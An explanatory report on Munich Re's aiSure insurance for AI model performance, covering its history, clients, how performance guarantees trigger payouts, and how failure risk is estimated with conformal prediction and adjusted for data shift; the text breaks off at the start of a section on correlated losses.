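# Munich Re's aiSure: insuring the performance of AI models

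## What aiSure covers and who has bought it

aiSure is a line of insurance that pays when an artificial intelligence (AI) model falls short of an agreed level of performance. It comes from Munich Re, a German company that ranks among the world's leading reinsurers. A typical policy stands behind a promise that a software firm has made to its customers: that its model will catch 98% of fraudulent card payments, say, or value a house to within 10% of its sale price. Munich Re wrote the first policy of this kind in 2018, and it now sells cover both to firms that supply AI and to firms that use it.

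### What a reinsurer adds to a promise

An insurer agrees to bear a loss that another party would otherwise suffer, in exchange for a payment called the premium. Suppose that 1,000 firms each run a 1% risk of losing €100,000 in a given year. An insurer that covers all of them can expect about ten losses, or €1 million. If it charges each firm €1,400, it collects €1.4 million, which in most years will pay the claims and leave something for costs and profit. This works only if the losses are more or less independent. If one event hit all 1,000 firms, the insurer could owe €100 million. The insurer also sets a limit, which is the most that a policy will pay.

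A reinsurer insures other insurers, and sometimes businesses directly. In Moonstone's *When AI becomes the risk, who will insure it?* (2026), Justin Naylor, managing director of the South African insurer iTOO, explained that an insurer might keep about 5% of the risk on a new product and let reinsurers carry most of it, then raise its share to 20%, 30% or 50% as it learns about the risk. With a 5% share, the insurer would pay €50,000 of a €1 million claim. Munich Re can absorb many such claims because its insurance revenue in 2025 was about €60.4 billion and its net profit more than €6.1 billion, according to Insurtech Insights' *Munich Re Reports Strong 2025 Results, Net Profit Exceeds €6.1 Billion*.

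A bank considering a fraud detector from a start-up cannot easily judge how often the model will miss a fraud next year. The start-up can offer a performance guarantee, a promise to compensate the bank if the model falls below a stated level of accuracy, but that promise is worth no more than the money the start-up has left when the bank claims. An insurer with a large balance sheet makes the promise more credible. Munich Re argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that customers with such a guarantee can skip the long trials they would otherwise demand, so sellers close deals sooner. Deighan and Diesinger (2025), in *Insuring Non-Determinism*, interviewed the Munich Re underwriter Peter Bärnreuther for their podcast. He compared the policy to an approval stamp from the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, except that Munich Re also pays if the model underperforms. Both accounts come from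 the firm selling the insurance. Bärnreuther mentioned higher sales at two insured start-ups but gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how much the guarantee contributed.

### From one fraud detector to a product line

Munich Re dates its first AI policy to 2018 and describes the insured model only as an anti-fraud model. The client was very probably Fraugster, a German-Israeli start-up whose algorithm judged within milliseconds whether an online payment was fraudulent. Munich Re announced on 23 April 2018 that its analysts had tested the algorithm and that its subsidiary Great Lakes Insurance SE had insured it (Insurance-Canada.ca, *Munich Re, Fraugster improve security of online sales with artificial intelligence*, 2018). Fraugster had offered to reimburse online sellers for payments lost to fraud that the algorithm missed, and the policy moved that cost to Great Lakes. The announcement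 mentions no cover for honest customers wrongly turned away. That November, Intelligent Insurer's *Munich Re invests in Fraugster, seals partnership for fraud detection* (2018) reported that Munich Re had also invested in the start-up. That investment makes Fraugster weak evidence that an unconnected buyer would pay for the cover.

Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, reports that aiSure launched at the end of 2018, some months after the Fraugster announcement, and that few companies bought it at first. Sales grew as more companies adopted machine learning, and in 2021 Munich Re formed a dedicated AI insurance team. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Munich Re had insured its first large language model, the kind of AI that produces text, according to Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*. The article does not name the client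 or the model's task.

Munich Re may have sold this type of cover before it introduced the aiSure name. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at the insurer Mosaic, said in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* that Munich Re had offered it since 2018 but had not branded it as AI insurance at the time. IT-Online, reporting on the South African launch in 2026, said the aiSure brand had launched in Europe four years earlier.

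Michael Berger led the team that built aiSure. Mplify's *Michael Berger* lists a doctorate in finance, a master's degree in information and data science, and earlier Munich Re posts in Munich and London designing unusual corporate insurance and reinsurance. Berger has worked from Palo Alto, California, since 2016. Munich Re's *Case Study* (2021), on Fraugster, still gives Berger's title as business development manager. By March 2024, Berger headed the team, known as Insure AI, with half its staff in the United States and half in Munich, according to Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024). The team's hiring was unusual for an insurer. Urosevic's *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve* reports that Berger told a Canadian industry conference that Munich Re had recruited researchers with doctorates in mathematics and statistics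 straight from universities, because the standard assumptions of insurance mathematics do not hold for AI errors.

Munich Re's website now lists Michael von Gablenz as head of Insure AI. The change probably happened between 28 October 2025, when Bärnreuther still spoke of Berger's team in the podcast, and 27 February 2026, when Mixides (2026) quoted von Gablenz under the new title in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. Bärnreuther was recalling how he joined the team, though, and may not have been describing its current leadership. Munich Re does not seem to have announced the change publicly. In an undated interview, *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, the company says that von Gablenz has worked on AI risk since 2018, but not when he became head.

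### Three kinds of cover

The oldest cover insures companies that sell AI against contractual liabilities. Barkr, for example, uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers pledge as collateral for loans. Munich Re's *aiSure* explains that Barkr has promised to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, and that Munich Re covers what Barkr owes. Bärnreuther described the claims process for a start-up that finds faults in solar panels and had guaranteed its customers 100% detection with no false alarms. The customer reports an error and supplies proof, the start-up pays the customer, and the start-up then claims the amount from Munich Re.

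In this arrangement the customer's contract is with the seller, and the sales material does not explain what happens if the seller cannot pay. In January 2023 a Berlin court appointed a provisional insolvency administrator for Fraugster Services GmbH after a funding round fell through, according to PLUTA (2023), the administrator's firm. Whether customers can collect from the insurer in such a case depends on the wording of the policy and on insolvency law, and Munich Re has not published the Fraugster policy. According to the Fraugster case study, the policy also has exclusions, a limit and deductibles (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears). The customer therefore gets a promise from a financially strong company, but only up to the policy's limit.

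Own-damages cover is for companies that use AI in their own operations, whether they built the model or bought it. Munich Re introduced it after the cover for sellers, at first under the separate name aiSelf, as its *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* shows. Munich Re's standard example is a carmaker that uses an AI model for the final quality check before cars leave for the showroom. If the model's error rate rises above the threshold in the policy, the carmaker sends out substandard cars, and the insurance pays for the resulting financial loss. The carmaker can claim without a customer suing or anyone proving that the engineers were careless. The cover can extend to lost revenue and business interruption, and one policy can cover several models.

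Part of the appeal is that older policies were not designed for this kind of loss. Cyber insurance covers attacks and data breaches, and professional indemnity insurance covers mistakes by human professionals. Stefano Cavalieri, who leads the product at iTOO, told IT-Online that if a lawyer checks a draft written by an AI tool, an error in it falls under professional indemnity because a person approved the work. He said aiSure is meant for models that make critical decisions on their own. That is iTOO's reading for South Africa, and it seems narrower than Munich Re's own description, which doesn't require the model to act alone.

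The third kind covers legal liabilities, so it applies only when somebody sues. Munich Re's example is a company that uses an opaque model to screen job applicants or rank patients for admission and is then sued for discriminating against a protected group. As evidence of the risk, Munich Re cites a 2023 settlement in which a tutoring company that had used AI in hiring agreed to pay 365,000 dollars to resolve a case from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A separate copyright policy covers both providers and users of generative AI, including their legal costs, when someone alleges that a generated image or text is substantially similar to a protected work.

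These liability covers are newer than the rest. At the time of the March 2024 interview, Berger was still working out copyright and discrimination policies with existing clients. The team planned to treat discrimination as a kind of error, measured against a fairness standard, so that it could reuse its existing methods for inaccurate predictions. Those methods can estimate how often a model treats groups unequally, but not how often people will sue or what courts will award, which also affect what such a policy costs the insurer.

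### Clients, partners and the missing totals

Munich Re's 2026 product page lists ten companies as clients, plus two insurers that resell the cover. It gives much more detail about some clients than others.

| Client | What its product does | What Munich Re states about the cover |
|---|---|---|
| LiveEO | Checks satellite data for deforestation, to help firms comply with EU rules | Pays eligible losses from incorrect classifications |
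| Sustaind | Tracks legal requirements in more than 120 countries | Great Lakes Insurance SE stands behind the product |
| MKIII | Assesses borrowers for credit unions | Pays losses from prediction errors, data drift and shifts in borrower behaviour |
| Instnt | Screens for fraud against businesses | Munich Re reinsures a fraud-loss programme |
| Barkr | Values luxury goods used as collateral | Covers Barkr's promise to pay for wrong valuations |
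| BforeAI | Predicts which web domains attackers will use | Performance guarantee |
| SeismicAI | Gives early warning of earthquakes | Performance guarantee |
| FUGU | Detects fraud in online sales | Performance guarantee |
| Growers Edge | Supplies crop plans to farmers through retailers | Warranty on the crop plans |
| Deep Instinct | Blocks ransomware and other malware | No details |

All ten sell their technology or services to others. Munich Re illustrates its cover for own damages and legal liabilities with invented examples and names no buyers. In *Insuring AI*, a talk by Munich Re's underwriting lead for AI risks in North America, Prosiegel (2023) said the clients were both corporations and tech start-ups, but Bärnreuther said in 2025 that more of the business came from AI vendors, most of them start-ups. IT security had produced the most cases by far, followed by renewable energy.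 One of the energy clients is TWAICE, which guarantees its estimates of battery health. Bärnreuther also said that the team still examined every case individually and was "not yet in a really production mode", which suggests a small number of custom policies.

Since then Munich Re has begun to sell through other insurers. In early 2024 it was writing AI policies through primary insurers in its own group, though Berger was open to reinsuring other companies' policies. Munich Re took that step in February 2026 through a partnership with Mosaic, a specialist insurer with a base in Bermuda. Mosaic's cyber specialists sell and underwrite the policies, which provide up to 15 million of cover in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, while Munich Re supplies technical expertise and analysis, as Mixides reports. Von Gablenz described the deal as bringing aiSure to the reinsurance side. The 15 million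 limit is substantial for a start-up, but it might cover only a small part of a bad year's losses at a large bank that runs all its card payments through one model.

iTOO followed in South Africa in March 2026. Later that year Naylor told Moonstone that more than 100 prospective clients had approached the company, but that it was deliberately keeping the book small and did not expect to write hundreds of policies in the first year. Naylor's comparison was with cyber insurance, which iTOO introduced in 2015. It sold two or three cyber policies a year at the start, later two or three a month, and cyber is now one of its largest lines. The comparison is a hopeful one, but it also shows how far enquiries can run ahead of sales. The same caution applies to a Munich Re survey in which 63% of senior executives wanted to buy insurance against AI risks, a figure that appears in Insurance Business'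 *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage*. Saying yes to a survey costs an executive nothing.

Clients have made claims on aiSure policies. Berger told Risk & Insurance about one fraud model that happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data contained, and about another client whose model took a couple of months to recover after the underlying data changed. Bärnreuther recalled several small losses on a card-fraud model during the COVID lockdowns, possibly the same case as Berger's second. Neither gave an amount.

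aiSure's total premiums, number of policies and total claims paid do not appear to be public. They can't be worked out from the client list, which doesn't show what each client pays, how high its limit is, when its policy began or whether the policy is still in force. The list is also a skewed sample, because start-ups have good reason to advertise that Munich Re backs their models, while banks that insure themselves against their own models' mistakes have little reason to tell anyone. Calculating aiSure's profitability would require its premiums, claims and running costs over the same years, including the cost of the data scientists who study each model by hand. Munich Re's group accounts are too large to reveal aiSure's results. If aiSure brought in €60 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of the group's insurance revenue.

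## What makes the policy pay

Munich Re has not published an aiSure policy, but the company, its partners and its clients have described enough of the terms to show how one works. The seller's performance guarantee must specify which outputs count, how the parties will check them against the truth, how much error they will tolerate and over what period, and what the seller owes if the model does worse.

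### From a missed target to a payment

Munich Re's 2024 white paper *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a seller who guarantees that a fraud detector will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. The customer, say a bank, waits until it knows which transactions were fraudulent and compares them with the ones the model flagged. If the model missed more than 1% of the fraudulent ones, the seller owes the bank compensation, which Munich Re covers up to the policy's limit.

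Dennis Bertram of Mosaic told The Royal Gazette that the threshold differs for each model and is written directly into the policy. The parties monitor it with data they already hold on predictions and outcomes. Bertram added that regulators are comfortable with the arrangement because insurers have long covered payments a business owes under a contract. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from public material that each guarantee has its own limit, the premium rises with the volume of use, and the seller reports regularly to the insurer.

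Under the white paper's terms, the policy pays only if the model misses its target and somebody has suffered damage. Munich Re states this rule for generative AI, but presents it as treating a generative model like any other.

### Why nobody has to prove negligence

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the harm. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024) sets out why this is difficult with AI. The developers may not have been able to foresee the error, it may be impossible to explain, and the model may contain work by several companies. A guarantee avoids these difficulties because the seller has promised a result, so the bank only has to show that the model missed the target and what that cost.

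Michael Berger told Risk & Insurance that the trigger works "regardless of what the underlying reason is", and that the team had not really seen a loss caused by a data scientist's mistake. A policy that covered only losses caused by carelessness might have paid neither of the claims Berger described. One of them followed a change in the data that the client's monitoring was slow to detect, and lawyers could have argued at length about whether that was careless.

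Causes can still matter if the guarantee mentions them. MKIII's model predicts how often borrowers will default. According to Lucas, in *AI makes mistakes?*, the cover pays only for "excess errors" by the model, not for losses due to interest rates or the wider economy. If unemployment doubles and defaults rise, somebody has to work out how much of the rise to attribute to the model's errors. This description of the cover came from the head of Armilla, a start-up that helped MKIII obtain cover from other reinsurers, so Munich Re's contract, which covers shifts in borrower behaviour, may differ.

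### The TWAICE battery guarantee

TWAICE's software estimates a battery's state of health, usually the share of its original capacity that remains. Without such an estimate, a manufacturer may have to remove the battery and test it in a laboratory. In 2022 the trade magazine Carrier Management quoted Berger as saying that customers are compensated if the estimate is off by more than 2%. TWAICE promised them eight times what they paid for the analytics. Its *Guaranteed performance or your money back!* has "8 times what you paid to TWAICE", and electrive's trade report *Twaice issues new guarantee on battery analysis findings* (2022) agrees. The Carrier Management quotation has "eight times what they paid (for the battery)", but the bracketed words, probably an editor's addition, appear to be a mistake.

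Suppose a bus operator pays €500 to have a €50,000 battery analysed. Eight times the fee is €4,000, while eight times the battery's price would be €400,000.

The customer can check the estimate with a validation procedure in the software, according to a TWAICE product sheet. The public wording leaves unclear whether 2% means percentage points or a percentage of the true value. If a battery's true health is 70% and the estimate is 71.8%, the error is 1.8 points but about 2.6% of the true value, so the customer would be paid only under the second reading. It is also unclear which period's fees count.

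The payment also has little to do with the customer's loss. An operator who scraps a good battery two years early could lose much more than €4,000. An operator who spots the error in time loses nothing but, under the published wording, still receives the payment.

### One error or an error rate

TWAICE's wording applies to each estimate. Berger said an aiSure policy can also depend on an error rate. The difference matters in fraud detection. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re describes a guarantee to catch every fraud, with a payment for the loss from each one missed. The guarantee in the white paper is to catch at least 99%. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 frauds in a year, each worth €200.

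| Frauds missed | Guarantee to catch every fraud | 99% guarantee, paying for all misses | 99% guarantee, paying only for misses beyond 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | €18,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 101 | €20,200 | €20,200 | €200 |
| 150 | €30,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 |

The white paper refers to a payout "amounting to the losses incurred", which suggests that all the misses count once the model crosses the threshold. Prosiegel described the insured risk as errors above expectation, which fits the last column better, though this comes from a slide, not a contract. If all the misses count, the 101st raises the payout by €20,200, so the bank and the seller have good reason to dispute a single doubtful transaction.

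The parties have to settle more than the rate. If they count frauds by number rather than value, a model can catch 99.5% and still miss the 50 largest. If they ignore false alarms, a model that blocks every payment gets a perfect score. If the period includes only 50 frauds, a single miss lowers the rate to 98%.

### Indemnity or parametric cover

Parametric cover for AI pays a preset amount when a specific failure occurs, according to the Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry. A parametric fraud policy might pay €25,000 whenever the catch rate falls below 99%, whether the bank has lost €5,000 or €500,000.

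By that test aiSure is indemnity cover, because the amount paid depends on the loss or on what the seller owes. Bertram told Souter, in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*, that Mosaic's version is indemnity-based but "parametric-like", since it responds automatically when the model crosses a measurable threshold. That description seems right for aiSure generally, because only the trigger, not the payment, resembles parametric cover.

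Mosaic promises quick settlement without lengthy investigations in its announcement, published in Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026). Checking whether the model missed its target could plausibly be quick, but the bank must still prove how much it lost, which can take time.

TWAICE's guarantee looks parametric to the customer, who receives a multiple of the fee without having to prove a loss. The insurer's policy is probably still indemnity cover, because it reimburses money that TWAICE owes the customer.

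### The bank that overvalues homes

Munich Re and Mosaic both use the example of a mortgage lender whose model overvalues homes. Suppose the policy guarantees that each valuation will be within 10% of the sale price, and the bank lends 95% of the valuation. The model values a home at €500,000, so the bank lends €475,000. The borrower soon defaults and the home sells for €400,000. The valuation was 25% too high, and the bank loses €75,000 before costs. With a correct valuation, it would have lent €380,000 and recovered all of it, so the policy should pay. If the borrower had kept up the repayments, the model would have been just as wrong, but the bank would have had no loss to claim.

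Now suppose the model had valued the same home at €440,000. The bank lends €418,000 and is short by €18,000 after the sale. The valuation was exactly 10% too high, which is within the threshold, so the bank bears the whole loss. If the model overvalues thousands of homes by 9%, the bank could lose millions even though every valuation is within the threshold. Bertram's example was a model that "consistently" overvalued properties. To cover that kind of error, the contract would need a measure of average error as well as a limit on each valuation.

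The date also matters, because house prices may fall between the loan and the sale, making a valuation that was correct at the time look too high. Munich Re refers to overvaluation on the date of signing, which excludes later market falls. It also says that it pays if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This standard is harder to apply than a fixed percentage, because human valuers disagree and the bank has stopped using them. The parties would need to agree on whose valuation counts, or the dispute over carelessness would become a dispute over what a competent valuer would have done.

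### How it differs from other cover

If an attack shuts down a factory's model and production stops, Berger considers the loss a matter for cyber insurance. But if the model keeps running and passes defective parts, probably nothing triggers the cyber policy.

Professional liability insurance usually requires negligent advice or a similar failing. Technology errors and omissions insurance, the version for technology firms, comes closest to aiSure. Munich Re argues in *Mind the Gap* that such policies require the "failure" of a product or service. A model that is persistently bad may meet that test, but a single invented answer or a short dip in accuracy may not. Munich Re benefits if buyers believe this gap in coverage exists, and it concedes that brokers and insurers have reached contradictory conclusions about what existing policies cover. According to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners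 with Munich Re*, Mosaic presents its cover as an addition to the older policies, which still deal with outages, data breaches and negligent deployment.

An uninsured warranty can give the customer the same rights as an insured one, but the seller has to pay any claims itself. A start-up that has €1 million in the bank and has guaranteed €100,000 to each of 20 customers would owe €2 million if one bad update made it miss every guarantee. Insurance can cover the shortfall, but the seller still owes anything it guaranteed beyond what Munich Re agreed to cover.

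### What changes for generative AI

A contract summary is harder to judge than a fraud prediction because it can be good in many different ways. Munich Re's white paper therefore proposes narrowing what is insured. The seller must evaluate the model on one specified task, because a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another. GPT-4, for example, scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test but could not solve hard programming problems. The seller must also limit the inputs, for example by restricting the topics and format of questions, and agree with Munich Re on what counts as a hallucination. The tests should cover the whole range of permitted inputs or a representative sample. If the data are too sensitive for that, the seller can instead test the model continuously with human feedback.

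A chatbot that answers only questions about an energy company's tariffs would fit these terms, but a general assistant that gives advice on anything would not. The chatbot's answer is wrong if it contradicts the price list, and two people checking it would nearly always agree.

Even a clear error may not trigger the policy. *Mind the Gap* recounts how a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to reimburse a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. If the airline had insured that chatbot on its error rate, one wrong answer would not have triggered a payout. The policy can fit discrimination claims even less well because, according to the white paper, a model may pass the agreed fairness measure and its user may still lose in court.

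Many sellers build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. An update can suddenly make the seller's product worse. According to the white paper, the parties can then pause the guarantee or the policy, change the threshold, or change the price. Suppose the guarantee allows 2% wrong answers and an update raises the error rate to 4%. Munich Re could suspend cover, accept a new threshold of 5%, or charge more.

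An insurer can reasonably refuse to cover a model it hasn't tested. But a pause removes the protection just when a loss is more likely, and for a reason that neither the seller nor the customer controls. If only the policy pauses, the seller still owes the customer but has no insurance. If the guarantee pauses too, the customer bears the loss. A buyer should find out how much notice it would get and whether errors made before the pause still count.

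Later practice looks similar, though the uses are more ambitious. Moonstone reported in August 2026 that iTOO, the South African partner, agrees on measurable indicators before it sets the trigger. Its examples include a document reviewer that misses critical clauses and a system that puts lower-grade fruit into an AA export shipment. These are still single tasks whose results people can check. Justin Naylor also described an airline whose AI hallucinated and sold too many discounted tickets, but did not say whether anyone had insured it.

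iTOO is seeing particular interest in AI agents, which take actions with less human involvement. An agent may take 20 steps to finish a job, so the contract has to say whether a wrong step counts or only a wrong result. iTOO's examples all concern results. The 2026 accounts of aiSure don't reveal whether any policy contains a pause clause or whether Munich Re has ever used one.

### Twelve threats out of 55

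Leung and colleagues checked 55 threats from AI against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each pair as expressly covered, unclear, excluded or not addressed. The study found that aiSure expressly covers 12 of the threats, while a liability policy from the start-up AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers 44.

These figures measure what insurers advertise, because the coders read product pages and not the contracts. If a page named hallucination, they counted it as covered. Leung and colleagues call the result an upper bound and note that none of the dedicated AI products has published detailed claims data. The total also depends on how finely one divides the threats. Ten of the 55 concern add-on skills for AI agents, and AIUC's broad wording about agent failures includes most of them. aiSure scores low partly because it insures a specific promise.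 Such a policy may well be easier to claim on than a broad one with many conditions.

Even the 12 are doubtful, because six of them are deliberate attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data or designing a payment to slip past a fraud detector. Stefano Cavalieri of iTOO told IT-Online that aiSure covers losses when an AI system fails to perform as intended, and the article limits this to non-malicious failures. If criminals learn how to fool a detector and its catch rate drops to 95%, Berger's account implies that the policy pays whatever the cause, while iTOO's implies that it may not. The answer depends on the wording of the particular policy.

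Public records of AI failures don't fill the gap either. In a companion study, Leung and three colleagues matched the same threats to 3,054 reported incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found none involving model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that Munich Re stresses most in its marketing. Berger had already described an insurance claim for drift by March 2024, but a company can make such a claim without telling the public.

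## How the chance of failure is estimated and priced

Public records of AI failures contain too little data to price a policy, so Munich Re estimates the risk separately for each model it insures. Munich Re says its staff first examine how the client builds, updates and monitors the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data, and then use the model's past results to estimate how likely it is to underperform.

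### The technical review

According to Prosiegel's slides, the first step is to review the business problem, how the data was prepared, how the model was trained, and how it will be monitored and updated. Suppose a seller trained a battery model on buses in Spain and now wants to guarantee its estimates for trucks in Norway. Excellent results in Spain would be little evidence that the model is accurate in Norway, so a reviewer would want Norwegian data or a narrower guarantee.

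The second step covers stress tests, the outlook for the business, and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. An average can hide this variation. A model that fails on 0.5% of cases for eleven months and 8.9% in the twelfth has the same yearly average, 1.2%, as one that fails on 1.2% every month. If the policy pays whenever a month's error rate exceeds 2%, it pays only for the first model. This is probably why Munich Re bases the premium on the stability of a model's performance as well as its quality.

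Only products that pass this review get cover, according to Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*, which summarizes the white paper *De-Risking AI Ventures*. Munich Re does not appear to have published how many models it has turned down, so outsiders can't tell how strict the review is.

### Running conformal prediction in reverse

Munich Re's published research relies mainly on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to build intervals containing the true answer with a stated probability. The method needs a calibration set, a set of cases with known answers that the developers did not use in training, because the model's errors on training cases will look too small.

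Suppose the calibration set contains 999 batteries. The analyst sorts the model's 999 errors by size and finds that the 900th smallest is 1.1 percentage points. If the next battery comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th, and the analyst can report a 90% interval of plus or minus 1.1 points. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

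An insurer starts with the interval instead, because the policy fixes it at, say, plus or minus 2 points. The insurer needs the failure probability, which is the chance that the error on a new case falls outside that interval. In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023), Singh, Sarna and colleagues, including Michael Berger, therefore run the method in reverse. They find the widest conformal interval that fits inside the tolerated one and use its chance of missing the true value to estimate the failure probability.

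In the simplest case, the calculation is short. If k of the n calibration errors exceed the threshold, then n − k do not. The widest interval that fits ends at the largest of those n − k errors. A new error has n + 1 possible places in the ranking, and n − k of them lie inside this interval. The estimated failure probability is the share that remains:

(k + 1)/(n + 1)

The extra 1 in the numerator makes the estimate slightly cautious. If the true failure probability is p, the estimate averages p + (1 − p)/(n + 1), which is just above p. An appendix to the paper gives a shortcut that drops this 1, which puts the average just below p. The difference is small in a large sample with several failures. But for a model with no failures in 99 cases, the full formula gives 1% and the shortcut gives zero, which is not a credible estimate.

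In this simple form, the method does little more than count past errors. It becomes more useful when the tolerance varies from case to case, as with a house valuation that must be within 10%, or when some past cases are more relevant than others.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, for which they could closely approximate the true failure probability. They generated between 100 and 1,000 data points from a formula with two inputs and random noise, fitted four types of model, and ran 100 trials with different splits between training and test data. The quantity being predicted averaged about 85, and a prediction failed if it was off by more than 10. For every model type and data size, the estimated risk was on average higher than the true risk. Individual estimates varied, especially in small samples and in the version that sets some data aside for calibration. Versions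 that retrain the model repeatedly gave steadier estimates, but it would be impractical for an insurer to ask a client to retrain a large model hundreds of times.

### From a probability to a premium

An insurer's expected claims equal the expected number of claims times their average cost. For AI, *Risk Assessment For ML Models*, a set of personal notes on a talk about Munich Re's approach, multiplies the number of times customers use the model by the probability of failure and the cost of a failure.

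A hypothetical battery model has a guarantee like TWAICE's, which pays eight times the fee for a bad estimate. The seller tests the model on 999 batteries and finds 11 errors beyond the threshold. The estimated failure probability is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1.2%. The payout costs 8 × 1.2% = 9.6% of the fee on average, or €48 on a fee of €500. The premium has to be higher than that to cover the insurer's expenses and leave a margin for uncertainty.

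The margin can be large. If the true failure probability were 1.5%, a test on 999 batteries would still produce 11 or fewer failures nearly one time in five. Instead of the observed rate of 1.1%, a cautious insurer might use the upper 95% confidence bound of about 1.8%, which raises the expected payout to more than 14% of the fee. With ten times as many test cases and the same share of failures, the bound would fall to about 1.3%. A seller with more test data could therefore get cheaper cover without improving its model.

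To price a guarantee on an error rate, the insurer must estimate the chance that the rate will exceed the guaranteed limit. Suppose a fraud detector faces 10,000 attempted frauds in a year, its seller guarantees that it will miss no more than 1% of them, and the misses are independent. If the true miss rate is 0.8%, the chance of breaking the guarantee is about 1%. At 0.9% the chance is about 13%, and at 1% it is a little under half. An insurer that underestimates the miss rate by a tenth of a percentage point could therefore charge far too low a premium.

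### When the mix of cases changes

All these estimates assume that future cases will resemble the calibration set. Covariate shift violates this assumption because the mix of inputs changes after testing, even though the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

Suppose 80% of the tested batteries operate in mild climates, where the model fails on 0.5% of them, and 20% in cold climates, where it fails on 4%. The average failure rate is 1.2%. If the seller then wins customers in Scandinavia and half the batteries are in cold climates, the average rises to 2.25%. The expected payout rises from 9.6% to 18% of the fee, although the model's failure rate in each climate hasn't changed.

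The insurer can correct for this by giving more weight to the cases that will become more common. Each weight is the group's future share divided by its share of the calibration set. With 1,000 invented test cases, the calculation looks like this:

| Climate | Cases | Failures | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 800 | 4 | 0.625 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Cold | 200 | 8 | 2.5 | 500 | 20 |
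| Total | 1,000 | 12 | | 1,000 | 22.5 |

The weighted failure rate is 22.5/1,000, or 2.25%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on only 200 cold-climate batteries. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted cases give about as precise an estimate as 640 unweighted ones. If the seller had tested no cold-climate batteries, weighting could not have corrected the estimate.

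Singh and colleagues also tested this on 1,000 simulated data points with increasingly strong shifts. All the versions stayed conservative on average when the shift was mild, but only the reweighted ones did when it was strong. The reweighted estimates also varied widely, even though the researchers assumed they knew the correct weights. An insurer would have to estimate the weights by comparing old inputs with new ones, so its estimates would probably be worse.

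### When the right answers change

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, a manufacturer might change its battery chemistry so that the same voltage readings indicate a different state of health. Because the inputs look the same as before, reweighting leaves the estimate at 1.2%, even if the model now fails on 10% of batteries.

Only new cases with known answers can reveal the problem, and those answers may come slowly. A bank learns of some frauds only when customers dispute the payments, and a battery owner may need a laboratory test. Singh and colleagues leave arbitrary shifts to future work, and note that customers' behaviour in finance can change abruptly. This is a difficulty for Munich Re because several of its named clients detect fraud or assess borrowers.

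Munich Re nevertheless advertises its cover for companies' own AI models as protection against drift. This isn't unreasonable, since insurers often cover risks they can't estimate precisely. But the price has to be based partly on other evidence, such as how much the model's accuracy varied in earlier years and how quickly the client would notice a decline. Michael von Gablenz has acknowledged that failure rates and data drift are technically difficult to quantify, according to Munich Re's summary of an interview with a Chinese insurance newspaper.

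### Later work on classifiers and language models

Many insured models choose between categories, such as fraud and no fraud, instead of predicting a number. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of estimating how often such models choose wrongly. One method uses the model's confidence scores without correction, though they are often too high. Others correct those scores using a calibration set. The last method is a version of reverse conformal prediction.

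The researchers used five collections of images and averaged their results over 100 random splits into calibration and test data. Reverse conformal prediction generally did best on the three collections with about 100 categories or fewer, but a correction that groups cases with similar confidence scores was more accurate on the two largest. Another correction, isotonic regression, was often accurate but tended to underestimate the risk, which is more dangerous for an insurer than overestimating it.

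Ghandwani and colleagues conclude that the conformal method was conservative throughout, although for one collection they report this only for most models. They haven't proved that it always will be. The regression method shrinks an interval until it fits inside the tolerated one. A classifier's single answer can't be shrunk, so they use a slightly larger set of answers and lose the guarantee. They also say the method still needs to be extended to handle data drift. They don't compare these methods with simply counting the wrong answers in the calibration set, which an insurer with enough labelled cases could do.

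Munich Re's researchers have since turned to language models. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. The sets of answers were supposed to include the correct one 90% of the time, but for several models, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of that in more than half of the pairs.

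Lin and colleagues then gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new subject, using software that represents each question's meaning as a list of numbers. This raised the median success rate for every model, but it also made the sets of answers somewhat larger. The method needs a batch of questions from the new subject, though not their answers. It remains untested on open-ended text, which is what most commercial language models produce. A chatbot's reply has no fixed list of alternatives, so researchers would first need another way to score how wrong it is.

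Munich Re says it has developed methods that can price the performance risk of AI automatically and in real time, and refers readers to the 2023 and 2024 papers. Neither paper shows which method Munich Re uses to price actual policies. Peter Bärnreuther said in 2025 that the team still examined every case individually, which suggests that underwriters' judgment remains important.

### Correlated losses

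A good estimate for each model is not enough if the models fail together. Insurers call losses that tend to strike many policies at once correlated losses. Suppose an insurer has N equal policies, the loss on each has a standard deviation of s (a measure of how far it typically strays from its average), and the correlation between any two policies is r. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy is then:

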